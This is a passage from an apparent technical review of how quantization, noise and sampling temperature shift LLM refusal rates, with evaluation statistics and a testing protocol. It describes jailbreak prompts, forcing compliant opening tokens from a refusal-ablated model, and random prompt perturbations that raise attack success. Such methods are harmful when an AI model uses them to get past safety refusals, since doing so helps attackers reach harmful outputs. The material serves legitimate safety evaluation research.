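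Choosing an equivalence margin means judging how large a difference would matter in practice. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) uses ±2 points, which its authors thought was the smallest difference that could affect a decision to deploy. One of its comparisons was both statistically significant and equivalent within that range, so an effect can be real and still too small to matter. But the same change in points is proportionally larger when the baseline is low. A rise in harmful compliance from 0.5% to 2% would fit inside ±2 points and quadruple the number of harmful answers.

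Evaluators also need to choose the tolerance before they see the results. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) points out that a range derived from the data rules out only effects larger than that range. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model matched its original and found that none had declared a numerical tolerance beforehand.

#### What an 8-bit copy adds

McNemar's test accounts for chance in the choice of prompts, but it cannot show whether a shift comes from the change being studied or from something incidental, such as different serving software. Kaya therefore put an 8-bit copy through the same steps as the 4-bit one. On the jailbreak prompts, the 8-bit Llama's compliance changed by −1.3 points, which is within the range expected from chance, compared with −10.3 points for the 4-bit copy. The conversion process alone is therefore unlikely to have caused the larger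 shift.

The 8-bit copy also needs checking, because some 8-bit methods change behaviour. Abbas and colleagues tested LLM.int8(), a common method that rounds activations as well as weights. With this method, SmolLM2-1.7B's refusal rate on harmful prompts was 9.2 percentage points higher than at 16 bits. Its labels also depended on which prompts the software processed together in a batch. Shuffling 520 prompts changed 35 labels at 8 bits and only one at 16 bits. The 4-bit format in the same study leaves activations at 16 bits, and batching hardly affected its answers in the multiple-choice tests. An 8-bit copy that rounds only the weights is therefore the better control, along with a rerun of the original.

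### When the judge changes along with the model

None of these statistics can detect a judge that makes more mistakes on the copy's replies than on the original's. Abbas and colleagues describe the problem with a short formula:

*m* = *s* *t* + (1 − *u*)(1 − *t*).

Here *t* is the true refusal rate and *m* is the measured one. The judge's *sensitivity* (or recall), *s*, is the share of real refusals that it labels as refusals. Its *specificity*, *u*, is the share of other replies that it correctly labels as non-refusals. The first term is the share of all replies that are refusals the judge catches, and the second is the share that it wrongly labels as refusals.

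Suppose a model truly refuses 80% of harmful prompts both before and after compression, and the judge never labels a compliant response as a refusal (*u* = 1). With a sensitivity of 0.9, the measured refusal rate is 0.9 × 80% = 72%. If compression makes the model phrase its refusals less conventionally and sensitivity falls to 0.8, the measured rate becomes 64%. The evaluator then reports an 8-point drop in refusals that never happened. With enough prompts, the drop would be significant under McNemar's test, because the labels did change in one direction.

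The error would also distort the estimates of separation (*d′*) and threshold (*c*). If the same model truly refuses 10% of harmless prompts, its measured refusal rate on them falls from 9% to 8%. Measured *d′* then falls from 1.92 to 1.76 and measured *c* rises from 0.38 to 0.52, which would wrongly suggest that the model had become less guarded and slightly worse at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones.

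A judge distorts the measured shift much less if its error rates stay the same. When *s* and *u* are fixed, the measured shift equals the true shift multiplied by (*s* + *u* − 1). At *s* = 0.9 and *u* = 0.95, a true drop of 10 points is measured as 8.5. Such a judge preserves the sign of the shift if it does better than chance, and it cannot produce a measured shift when there is no true one.

One standard correction solves the formula for the true rate:

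*t* = (*m* + *u* − 1)/(*s* + *u* − 1).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it, with *s* and *u* estimated from replies that people have labelled. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result becomes unstable for weak judges, because the denominator is close to zero. It also notes that using one set of labelled replies for several models assumes that the judge is equally accurate on all of them. That assumption fails in the example above. An evaluator who measured the sensitivity of 0.9 on the original and applied it to the copy would calculate 64%/0.9 = 71%, and the false drop would grow from 8 points to 9.

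#### Keyword lists

Abbas and colleagues tested how well a typical keyword list detects refusals in very small models. The list searched the first 200 characters of each reply for 30 phrases, such as "I cannot". Two people independently labelled 90 replies to harmful instructions, then resolved their disagreements. The list had found only 33.3% of the refusals (95% interval 21 to 48%). It missed some because one family of models wrote "can't" with a curly apostrophe and the list used a straight one. It missed others because some models refused only after a long preamble. The 33% overstates the problem because the researchers deliberately included 20 replies with these two faults. Among the remaining replies, the list found 60% of refusals. After the researchers fixed the apostrophes and searched the whole reply, it found 80% in the full sample.

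They then estimated how much of the measured change at 4 bits was real. They used the corrected list and a safety classifier, Llama Guard, to sort all 12,480 replies into four groups. From the human labels, they calculated the share of replies in each group that truly refused or truly helped, then weighted those shares by the group's size at each precision to get corrected rates for all eight models together. The keyword list had recorded a 4.7-point drop in refusals at 4 bits. By the corrected estimate, harmful compliance rose by 2.6 points (95% interval 1.7 to 3.5). Of the rest of the drop, about 1.0 point was replies that neither refused nor helped, and 1.1 points were refusals that the list had missed.

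That interval is too narrow, because the calculation assumes that the share of harmful replies within each group is the same at 16 bits and at 4 bits. If the share were 2.6 points lower at 4 bits, the whole rise would disappear. In the human labels, the share is 4.9 points higher at 4 bits, but the interval runs from −23.1 to +31.0, so the labels barely test the assumption. WildGuard, a larger classifier, provides better evidence of a real rise. It labelled every reply and recorded a 3.9-point rise in harmful ones.

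#### Refusals without the usual words

A keyword list can also show a large drop in refusals when the model's behavior has almost not changed. *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied *cache eviction*, which saves memory by discarding parts of the attention cache. The study tested Qwen2.5-3B on 200 harmful requests, each placed after about 2,000 tokens of neutral filler. The model answered each request once with its full cache and once with only the first four tokens and the last 30% of the cache.

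Refusals fell from 98.0% to 80.5% when counted with a keyword list, but went from 99.0% to 99.5% when counted with HarmBench's classifier. The list and the classifier gave different labels to 56 replies, and a human annotator agreed with the classifier on 53 of them. Most were *soft refusals*, in which the model gives no help but doesn't use a stock phrase such as "I cannot". In the formula's terms, eviction had lowered the list's sensitivity and left the true rate about the same. The effect was larger in a 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B, where keyword refusals fell from 96.0% to 39.0% while the classifier found refusals throughout.

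Evaluators should not ignore a drop in keyword refusals, because it can reflect a real change. When Chen and colleagues repeated the Qwen test with 200 official HarmBench prompts, keyword refusals fell by 4.5 points and so did classifier refusals, from 97.0% to 92.5%. The gap between the two judges also disappeared without the filler, and under an eviction method that keeps the tokens the model attends to most. The human check covered only the replies on which the judges disagreed, so it could not reveal mistakes that both judges made.

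#### When judge and human agree only on the sign

Language-model judges read the whole reply, but they can still be far off on the size of a shift. In Kaya's test of 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B with a compliant opening, harmful replies rose by 6.2 points according to the judge, 11.0 according to Llama Guard, and 19.4 according to the human labels.

Kaya traces much of the gap to truncated replies. Generation stopped at 128 tokens, and 85% of the 4-bit copy's replies reached that limit. Many opened with something like a refusal, then began to help before they were cut off. Kaya, the human annotator, counted a reply as harmful once it had clearly begun to comply, while the judge tended to do so only if the harmful content itself appeared. The two disagreed on 27.9% of truncated replies and 12.9% of complete ones.

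The estimate from human labels, an increase of 19.4 points, is also imprecise. Kaya labelled all 101 pairs in which the judge had given the two replies different labels. Only the 4-bit reply was harmful in 34 of them, and only the original's in 9. That is strong evidence for the direction of the change, but it accounts for just 4.4 of the 19.4 points. The other 15 come from 50 randomly chosen pairs that represent the remaining 461 prompts. Kaya drew these pairs from two groups, and in the larger group each pair represents about 16 prompts, so a single label can move the estimate by 2.8 points. The 95% interval runs from +6.0 to +33.4 points. It seems safe to say that the 4-bit copy continued harmful replies more often, but not by how much.

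Human labels are an imperfect standard. Joad and colleagues had three annotators label replies to XSTest, and pairs of them agreed on 89.7 to 95.3% of the replies. On a different set of 2,250 labelled XSTest replies, *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) found that the best of seven automatic judges had a specificity of 0.942. With that judge, a model that never refused a harmless prompt would still appear to refuse nearly 6% of them. Small differences in over-refusal between models therefore mean little, but a constant error largely cancels when a model is compared with a modified copy of itself.

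### A test protocol

The following steps apply to any altered copy, whether someone compressed it, fine-tuned it or biased its output tokens.

1. **Fix the plan first.** Choose matched harmful and harmless prompts, one definition of refusal for both sets, and an equivalence margin for each. Estimate churn from a small pilot and use it to work out how many prompts the test needs.
2. **Run the original, the altered copy and a control on the same prompts.** For quantization, the control is a weight-only 8-bit copy. For other changes, rerun the original (with new seeds if the model samples its replies). Keep the system prompt, batching and decoding settings the same, and let replies run long enough to show whether the model helps.
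3. **Label every reply with two different kinds of judge.** Neither should have any sign of which model wrote the reply. Run language-model judges at temperature 0, and give incoherent text its own label.
4. **Report both directions of change.** For each prompt set, give the two rates, the numbers of newly refused and newly answered prompts, the shift with its interval, and the result of McNemar's test. Correct for the number of tests. Then calculate *d′* and *c*.
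5. **Have people check both models' replies.** They should label all the pairs on which a judge's label changed, plus a good number of random pairs on which it did not. Estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately for the original and the copy.
6. **Repeat any surprising result on new prompts.** On Kaya's first 200 jailbreak prompts, 4-bit Qwen3-4B complied 10.0 points more often than the original. On 400 new ones the difference was 3.8 points and no longer significant after correction.

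A shift is credible when it is significant, clearly exceeds the control's, and has the same sign under both judges and the human labels. If the 90% interval lies inside the equivalence margin, any shift is too small to matter by the standard set in step 1. When neither condition holds, the result is inconclusive, and the evaluator needs more prompts.

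## Which way does quantization move refusal?

Quantization can move refusal in either direction, and published tests of 4-bit models differ on how often it makes them less safe. In one audit, every model compressed with either of two popular 4-bit methods refused fewer harmful prompts. In another, seven of nine models were no easier to attack after 4-bit compression. The results may differ partly because "4-bit" covers several procedures that introduce different errors into the weights.

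### How weight quantization works

A group of four weights might be 0.80, −0.70, 0.24 and 0.33. Sixteen values spaced 0.10 apart cover the range from −0.70 to 0.80. The software numbers them from 0 to 15 and stores each weight as the number of the nearest value.

| Original weight | Stored code | Value the model uses | Rounding error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 15 | 0.80 | 0 |
| −0.70 | 0 | −0.70 | 0 |
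| 0.24 | 9 | 0.20 | −0.04 |
| 0.33 | 10 | 0.30 | −0.03 |

The file also stores the group's lowest value and step size, so the software can turn the codes back into weights when the model runs. The model multiplies each weight by an incoming activation and adds the results. If all four activations are 1, the sum is 0.67 with the original weights and 0.60 with the rounded ones.

This procedure is called *round-to-nearest*, and it treats every weight separately. NF4, the 4-bit format that Abbas and colleagues tested, also rounds to the nearest value, but its sixteen values are closer together near zero, where most weights lie.

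*GPTQ* is designed to keep the layer's output accurate, even if some weights end up further from their original values. It first runs sample text through the model to measure which activations rise and fall together. It then rounds the weights one at a time, adjusting the remaining weights after each step to cancel the error so far. In the example, rounding 0.24 down to 0.20 loses 0.04. If the last two activations always move together, GPTQ adds that 0.04 to the last weight, making it 0.37, which rounds to 0.40. The output is now 0.70, an error of 0.03 instead of 0.07, although the last weight ends up further from its original value than with plain rounding.

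*AWQ* (activation-aware weight quantization) also uses sample text, but it does so to find the weights that multiply large activations. Suppose the third activation is usually 10 and the others are 1. The exact output is then 2.83, and plain rounding gives 2.40. Nearly all of the error comes from the third weight. AWQ doubles that weight before rounding and halves its activation to compensate. The doubled weight, 0.48, rounds to 0.50, and the output becomes 2.90.

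*GGUF* is a file format used by llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers, and by applications built on it, such as Ollama. GGUF files come in many precisions. In the label Q4_K_M, the 4 is the nominal number of bits per weight, the K marks a scheme that nests small blocks of weights inside larger ones, and the M ("medium") means some of the more sensitive weights get extra bits. Q4_K_M therefore averages 4.85 bits, compared with about 4 for typical AWQ and GPTQ copies, according to Banterhearts' *Technical Report 142 v3* (2026), from a research programme that tests models on consumer hardware.

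By default, none of these methods uses harmful requests to decide how to round, so a quantized copy can reproduce ordinary text closely and still have a different margin on a harmful prompt. As one remedy, *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) proposes scoring the weights by how critical they are, keeping the top few percent at 16 bits and quantizing the rest to 4.

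### Large losses in one audit, few in another

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested whether a quantized model that keeps its general quality also keeps its safety. The audit covered 51 combinations of model and format, using six models with 1.2 to 7.6 billion parameters. Six combinations served as baselines, at 16 bits for the four smaller models and 8 bits for the two largest. The main quality score was BERTScore, which measures how close a model's text is in meaning to a reference answer. The refusal rate came from 220 harmful prompts per combination, 100 from AdvBench and 120 jailbreaks.

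In nine combinations, quality held steady or improved while refusals fell by 12 to 68 points. Seven of these were among the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds. The other four AWQ and GPTQ builds, all of Qwen models, also refused less often, but their quality fell too, so a quality check would have given some warning. The Banterhearts report gives the full results for all 51 combinations.

| Format | Compressed builds | Change in refusal of harmful prompts, lowest to highest (points) | Builds where quality held but refusal fell by over 10 points |
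|---|---|---|---|
| GGUF Q6_K | 6 | −5 to +5 | 0 |
| GGUF Q5_K_M | 6 | −2 to +3 | 0 |
| GGUF Q4_K_M | 6 | −10 to +1 | 0 |
| GGUF Q3_K_S | 6 | −14 to +19 | 1 |
| GGUF Q2_K | 6 | −57 to +16 | 1 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 5 | −62 to −14 | 3 |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 6 | −68 to −12 | 4 |

These changes were measured with keyword patterns. Labels from a language-model judge, Gemma 3 12B, confirmed large losses of 22 to 44 points in the AWQ and GPTQ builds of the two Llama models and the GPTQ build of Phi-2. They did not confirm the losses in the GGUF builds. By those labels, the two GGUF builds in the last column each lost only 3.6 points, well short of the 10-point cutoff. Kadadekar reports that relabelling with a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, left the status of all nine combinations unchanged, but the keyword results still differ from the first judge's.

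The counting method matters just as much for Q4_K_M, a common format for running models at home. No Q4_K_M build's refusal rate changed by more than 2.7 points when the judge classified the responses. Llama-3.2-3B's rate fell by 10 points, exactly the cutoff, when refusals were counted by keywords, even though the judge classified all its responses to harmful prompts as refusals both before and after compression.

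The second audit's conclusion was much more reassuring. *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) tested nine models from six families at 16 bits, 8 bits with GPTQ and 4 bits with AWQ. Each version was run at six temperatures from 0 to 1, giving 161 configurations and about 322,000 replies, or roughly 2,000 per configuration. A panel of six judge models labelled the replies. The main measure was *attack success*, the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful reply.

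Attack success stayed the same or fell at 4 bits in seven of the nine models. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, where it rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. This model was also the weakest before compression. Prasad and Pal conclude that standard 4-bit and 8-bit copies can be reasonable for strongly aligned models. The combined effect of compression and a high temperature was mostly no larger than the sum of their separate effects.

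Another evaluation, which covered 66 quantized copies of four models made with six methods, found that no method was consistently safest across benchmarks, precisions and models. Methods designed for 4-bit or 2-bit precision did well at the precision they were designed for. In an older test, *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* (2024) randomly altered harmful prompts and found that models with 8-bit weights and activations stayed about as safe as before, while models with 4-bit weights tended to become less safe. Llama 3's safety score fell by 10.5%.

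### Opposite changes that cancel in an average

None of these audits shows what happened to harmless requests. Abbas and colleagues measured those too, and their average over eight models hides large changes in individual models. Going from 16 bits to 4 raised refusals of XSTest's safe prompts by 22.4 points in Qwen2.5-0.5B but lowered them by 15.2 points in the larger Qwen2.5-1.5B. The fall offset much of the rise, and the pooled refusal rate only went from 18.6% to 19.1%.

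Results for harmful prompts vary similarly across models. Non-refusal on AdvBench rose by an average of 4.7 points, but one model, SmolLM2-1.7B, accounts for about half of that rise. The table gives each model's changes and the outcome they most resemble. An asterisk marks a change that was significant after correction for multiple tests. "No clear change" means only that the test found no significant change.

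| Model | AdvBench refusals at 16 bits | Change in non-refusal, AdvBench (points) | Change in over-refusal, XSTest (points) | Closest outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 4.8% | +4.0* | No clear change | Less guarded or worse separation |
| SmolLM2-360M | 14.4% | +9.8* | −7.2* | Less guarded |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 91.5% | −1.0 | +22.4* | Worse separation |
| Gemma-3-1B | 90.6% | +6.2* | No clear change | Less guarded or worse separation |
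| TinyLlama-1.1B | 1.2% | −1.2 | No clear change | None |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 98.3% | +0.4 | +5.2* | More cautious or worse separation |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 99.8% | +0.8 | −15.2* | Less guarded or better separation |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 63.1% | +18.5* | No clear change | Less guarded or worse separation |

Only SmolLM2-360M changed significantly on both sets, and it became less guarded. The labels for the other models are more tentative.

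Qwen2.5-0.5B's refusals of safe prompts rose by 22.4 points, but its refusals of harmful AdvBench prompts rose only from 91.5% to 92.5%. Under the bell-curve model, a fall in threshold large enough to add that much over-refusal would have raised AdvBench refusals to at least 97%. Qwen's separation between safe and harmful prompts probably fell as well, so the extra refusals of safe prompts brought almost no extra protection.

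After quantization, Qwen2.5-1.5B refused far fewer safe prompts and almost as many harmful ones. This fits a model that has become less likely to refuse in general at least as well as one that has become better at telling harmful prompts from safe ones. The original already refused 519 of the 520 AdvBench prompts, which left little room to see a change. If only its threshold for refusing had risen, by enough to remove 15.2 points of over-refusal, its AdvBench refusal rate would have fallen only to about 99.4% or a little lower. The observed rate was 99.0%, or four fewer refusals than the original. Distinguishing the two explanations would take harder harmful prompts.

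A model can also move in opposite directions at different precisions. The 8-bit copy of SmolLM2-1.7B refused more harmful prompts than the original, but the 4-bit copy's refusal rate fell by 18.5 points. At 4 bits, the label changed on 28.1% of prompts, which works out to about 23% of all prompts newly answered and 5% newly refused.

#### AdvBench and XSTest are not matched

All of these labels come from comparing AdvBench's blunt instructions with XSTest's safe but alarming-sounding prompts, and the two sets differ in many ways besides harm. A compressed model that reacts more strongly to words such as "kill" could refuse many more XSTest prompts while responding to AdvBench as before. That would look like worse separation in the table, but a test with matched wording might show a lower threshold for refusing.

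The two columns of changes also come from different judges. Abbas and colleagues counted AdvBench refusals with their corrected keyword list and XSTest refusals with WildGuard. They could compare WildGuard's XSTest labels with human labels on only eight replies. XSTest's 200 unsafe contrasts would be a much better comparison for its safe prompts than AdvBench is. WildGuard labelled the replies to those unsafe prompts in the same study, but the paper does not analyse them. Analysing them would take little extra work and would help check the table.

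### What could explain the disagreement?

The two large audits disagree even though both included 4-bit AWQ. All five of Kadadekar's AWQ builds refused less than their baselines, while at least seven of Prasad and Pal's nine were no easier to attack. The disagreement must come from some other difference in the models, the builds or the tests.

#### Different models

Quantization may reduce refusals only in weakly aligned models, as Prasad and Pal's result for SmolLM3-3B suggests. Abbas and colleagues' results partly support this. The two models that scored above 98% on AdvBench before quantization lost less than a percentage point, while SmolLM2-1.7B, which started at 63.1%, lost the most. Models that started near zero had few refusals to lose.

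Kadadekar's results do not fit the pattern. Llama-3.2-1B refused 93.6% of harmful prompts at 16 bits, the highest rate of the six models, but its refusal rate also fell the most, to 25.5% with GPTQ.

Kadadekar's audit and the study by Abbas and colleagues both include this model and Qwen2.5-1.5B, so their results can be compared with the model held fixed.

| Change in refusal of harmful prompts (points) | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
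|---|---|---|
| NF4 (Abbas and colleagues) | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| GGUF Q4_K_M (Kadadekar) | −3.2 | −4.1 |
| AWQ (Kadadekar) | −61.8 | −24.5 |
| GPTQ (Kadadekar) | −68.2 | −47.7 |

Differences between models cannot produce this gap, because each column follows one model.

#### Different prompts and judges

The different prompts explain only some of the gap. Abbas and colleagues used only AdvBench, while over half of Kadadekar's harmful prompts were jailbreaks, which are harder to refuse. But a fall of 68.2 points on Kadadekar's 220 prompts means the GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-1B refused 150 fewer. At most 120 of those lost refusals could have been on jailbreaks, so at least 30 were on the 100 AdvBench prompts. With NF4, the same model refused two fewer of Abbas and colleagues' 520 AdvBench prompts.

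Differences in judging do not account for the whole gap either. By Gemma's count, the loss for that GPTQ copy is 44 points rather than 68, which is still very large compared with the NF4 result. Judging matters much more for the GGUF results, where whether any loss appears can depend on the judge.

#### Different builds and software

The remaining differences lie in how people made the quantized copies and ran them. The number of bits explains them poorly. Q3_K_S uses about 3.5 bits per weight, fewer than AWQ, yet it reduced Llama-3.2-1B's refusals by 13.6 points, while AWQ reduced them by 61.8. Because GPTQ and AWQ fit their rounding to ordinary sample text, they could plausibly damage refusals in a way that plain rounding does not. Kadadekar's audit cannot establish this, because the software changed along with the format.

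Banterhearts ran the GGUF models, including the baselines, in Ollama and the AWQ and GPTQ copies in Transformers, a widely used Python library (*Technical Report 134 v3*, 2026, the companion report on safety). Each AWQ or GPTQ copy therefore differed from its baseline in both its weights and the program that ran it. Programs can differ in how they format a chat prompt or decide where a reply ends, and either could affect refusals. Banterhearts acknowledges that the software may have contributed.

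The quality scores are a reason to take this possibility seriously. In Llama-3.2-1B, AWQ and GPTQ raised BERTScore by more than 8 points and ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, by 26 and 27 points. Rounding errors should not make a small model so much better at ordinary tasks. The scores came from tasks such as summarization and question answering, which were separate from the harmful prompts. The gain therefore could not have come from the model complying with harmful prompts instead of giving short refusals, which is how Banterhearts explains it. A difference in prompt formatting or reply length between the two programs seems a more likely cause, though nobody has tested it.

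The difference in software probably doesn't explain all of the losses, because they varied so much between copies that ran in the same library. Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 24.5 points with AWQ and 47.7 with GPTQ. Running the 16-bit originals in Transformers on the same 220 prompts would directly show how much of each loss came from quantization, which is still unknown. Abbas and colleagues avoided the software difference by running the 16-bit and 4-bit versions in the same library, but they tested neither AWQ nor GPTQ.

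The builds may also vary. Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ copies all used default settings, with groups of 128 weights, and different sample text or group sizes would leave different rounding errors. Kaya's matched controls address the related question of whether the pattern of rounding error matters or only its size.

#### Audits that measure only one failure

None of the 51 combinations in Kadadekar's audit fell into its "over-refusal" category, which required quality to fall and the refusal rate to rise by at least 5 points each. The audit measured refusals only on harmful prompts, so it could not have detected whether compression made models refuse harmless requests.

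The closest cases are two heavily compressed copies of Llama-3.2-3B. Measured by keyword matching, refusals of harmful prompts rose by 18.6 points at Q3_K_S and by 16.4 at Q2_K. Neither copy lost enough quality to meet the rule. Banterhearts describes them as refusing everything, but a test with only harmful prompts cannot show whether they refuse harmless ones. The judge found that the model refused every harmful prompt at every GGUF precision, so the rise may reflect a change in wording that made refusals easier to detect by keyword.

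Attack success has the same limitation, because it can fall when separation improves, when the threshold drops or when replies become more incoherent. *Q-resafe* (2025), which proposes a way to repair quantized models, measures their safety by attack success on harmful instructions, as Prasad and Pal do. Kaya's 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B, whose threshold fell while its separation barely changed, would easily have passed such a test. Some of the seven models that Prasad and Pal found no easier to attack may have changed in the same way.

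## Does quantization act like random noise?

Quantizing a model adds a small error to nearly every weight. Any error of that size may disrupt refusal, or the effect may depend on the particular pattern of errors. If the pattern matters, two 4-bit copies of the same model could behave differently, with one refusing more than the original and the other less, and audits of the two copies could disagree and both be correct. Researchers can test which explanation is right by adding other errors of the same size to the same model and comparing how refusals change.

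### What noise does on its own

In *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, Shahani, Miandoab and Scheutz (2025) added Gaussian noise (random numbers drawn from a bell curve centred on zero) to models' activations. Harmful-output rates rose by up to 27%, which suggests that noise tends to make models less safe.

Earlier work found that models tolerate noise better when it is added to their weights. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, moved each model's weights step by step in a random direction and measured safety at each distance. The models stayed about as safe as before within a certain distance, a region the paper calls a *safety basin*. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes safety as collapsing at the basin's edge, with almost no gradual decline beforehand. *AsFT* (2025)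 defines the basin as the region where attack success stays below a chosen cutoff, so a model that had begun to refuse everything would still count as inside it.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared noise and quantization in *Aligned but Fragile*. The table gives their results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on HarmBench requests. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better. The last three columns give attack success rated by three judges, the last of which counts any reply that doesn't open with a stock refusal as a success. Weight noise is measured in the paper's own units, and activation noise as a fraction of the activations' normal spread.

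| Change to the model | Perplexity | HarmBench classifier | Llama Guard 3 | No stock refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 10.7% | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| 4-bit weights | 9.0 | 21.0% | 18.3% | 22.8% |
| Weight noise, 1 | 10.4 | 14.7% | 11.0% | 16.3% |
| Weight noise, 1.5 | 13.9 | 15.7% | 15.3% | 21.7% |
| Weight noise, 2 | 20.8 | 16.7% | 22.3% | 28.3% |
| Activation noise, 0.05 | 9.6 | 14.2% | 12.0% | 16.5% |
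| Activation noise, 0.08 | 12.3 | 20.3% | 19.3% | 23.7% |
| Activation noise, 0.10 | 15.9 | 25.7% | 37.3% | 31.5% |
| Activation noise, 0.12 | 22.3 | 23.3% | 62.7% | 56.0% |

Every change raised attack success, but 4-bit quantization damaged ordinary prediction less than the mildest weight noise did, and damaged refusal more. This is an early sign that the two are not interchangeable. In Qwen2-7B-Instruct, the other model in the study, 4-bit quantization lowered attack success from 29.7% to 27.7%, as measured by the HarmBench classifier, while the mildest weight noise raised it to 31.4%. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance.

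### How unbiased noise can shift a rate

Noise can change a refusal rate even when it has no bias toward refusal or compliance. Suppose a model refuses 93 of 100 harmful prompts. Noise pushes the model toward refusal on some prompts and toward compliance on others, but 93 prompts can switch to compliance and only 7 can switch to refusal, so refusals will usually fall. If the same model refuses 7 of 100 harmless prompts, noise will usually raise that number for the same reason. Both refusal rates move toward 50%, so the model complies with more harmful prompts and refuses more harmless ones.

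The bell-curve model of refusal predicts the size of this effect. If the noise has standard deviation *s*, measured in units of each curve's width, it widens both curves by a factor of √(1 + *s*²) and divides *z*(*H*), *z*(*F*) and *d′* by the same factor. With *s* = 0.5, the factor is 1.12. Refusals of harmful prompts fall from 93% to 91%, refusals of harmless ones rise from 7% to 9%, and *d′* falls from 3.0 to 2.7.

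The effect of noise depends heavily on the model's starting rates. On jailbreak-style prompts, Llama-3.2-3B refuses or fails to fulfil 55.0% of harmful requests and refuses 9.5% of harmless ones. The same noise would lower the first rate only to 54.5% but raise the second to 12.1%. A model that complies with nearly half of jailbreaks should therefore show almost no average shift on them, while a model that refuses nearly every harmful request should look less safe. Liu and colleagues did not test harmless requests under noise, so their results cannot confirm the predicted rise in over-refusal.

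### Temperature as a source of noise

Sampling at a higher temperature adds randomness without changing the weights. Prasad and Pal found that this made vulnerable models' decisions very unstable. Their measure of flipped decisions reached 53.0% at a temperature of 1, even where average attack success changed only modestly.

Other tests also found large churn, and the direction of the overall shift depended on the model. In Larsen's test of Llama 3.1 8B, the share of prompts whose label flipped rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1. Across all four models in the study, however, compliance was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%. Larsen suspects that responses at that temperature were less coherent and so failed to give usable help, in which case the lower compliance would not make the models safer in any useful sense. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*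 (2025) found that raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 always made Llama-based models more harmful on average but had no discernible effect on Mistral-based ones.

Quantization can be hard to distinguish from sampling by churn alone. Kaya ran the original Llama-3.2-3B twice at a temperature of 0.7, supplying a compliant opening each time, and the two runs got different labels on 18.9% of prompts. A run of the original and a run of the 4-bit copy differed on 19.4%. For Qwen2.5-3B, the figures were 15.1% and 18.1%. That gap could be due to chance, but the 4-bit copy's labels were also less consistent from run to run than the original's.

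Random flips between refusal and compliance help an attacker who can try again, even if they cancel out on average, because the attacker can keep the best reply and ignore the rest. *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* made 25 copies of each harmful prompt and changed each one at random, for example by editing about 5% of the characters. The attack succeeded on a prompt if the share of compliant replies exceeded a cutoff, which the researchers set to balance the judge's errors. Success rates rose by up to 11 to 21 points in Llama 3, Phi 3 and Qwen 2 models.

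### Two shifts in opposite directions

To test whether quantization does more than change labels at random, Kaya first needed a reliable shift in compliance, and used two settings to look for one. In the *forced start*, the model received one of 562 harmful requests, along with the first eight tokens of a compliant reply. Kaya took those tokens from a copy of the same model with its refusal direction erased, and every version of the model continued from the same tokens. In the *free start*, the model received one of 400 jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak and wrote the reply from the beginning. A language-model judge labelled the replies, and the table gives the change in compliance at 4 bits, in percentage points. An asterisk marks a significant result.

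| Setting | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced start | 0.0 | +6.2* | −1.6 |
| Free start | −10.3* | −2.3 | +3.8 |

The forced start shows how easily a model continues once it is past its refusal. Two supplied tokens were enough to produce Qwen2.5-3B's shift of +6.8 points. With a generic opening, the shift was only +4.3 points and was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. The human labels give the same direction but a much larger estimate.

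Llama-3.2-3B's drop seems to depend on the model generating its own first words. When Kaya supplied a generic compliant opening on the same jailbreak prompts, the drop shrank to 1.3 points, well within the range expected from chance. This fits Qi and colleagues' finding that refusal depends heavily on the first few tokens. Kaya first saw a 14.5-point drop on 200 other prompts, then predicted its direction before running the 400. There was also a 5.0-point drop on SORRY-Bench, a separate set of harmful requests.

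Responses to harmless prompts give a rough idea of what changed. As already described, the 4-bit Llama had a lower threshold for refusing prompts written like jailbreaks. Qwen3-4B's threshold may have risen, since it refused 8.6 points fewer of the harmless jailbreak-style prompts and complied with slightly more of the harmful ones. The first result comes from an exploratory comparison, and the second was not significant after correction. Qwen2.5-3B refused 6.4 points fewer of XSTest's safe prompts, which would also fit a higher threshold, but that result was not significant after correction either.

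General damage from quantization does not explain these shifts. Kaya measured how much less probability each quantized copy assigned to the original model's harmless replies. At 4 bits, the drop was smallest for Llama-3.2-3B, at 0.038 nats (natural-log units) per token against about 0.14 for the other two models, yet its shift was the largest. Kaya did not benchmark practical tasks, so a different measure of capability might still correlate with the shifts.

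### Other errors of the same size

Kaya then built versions of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B with artificial rounding errors. For each weight matrix **W**, the real error is **E**, the 4-bit values minus the originals. Adding **E** to the original 16-bit weights should recreate the 4-bit copy's behaviour, and it did so closely. The controls then changed the pattern of the error while keeping its overall size:

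- The *mirrored* error, −**E**, has the opposite sign at every weight.
- A *shuffled* error keeps the values of **E** but rearranges them at random within each group of 64 weights.
- A *Gaussian* error replaces **E** with random noise, scaled so that each row of the matrix moves as far as it does under real rounding.

Kaya also halved and doubled the real quantization error. For each model, the table shows the change in compliance, in points, under each version of the error. It covers only the one setting where that model had shifted.

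| Error added | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit copy | +6.2 | −10.3 |
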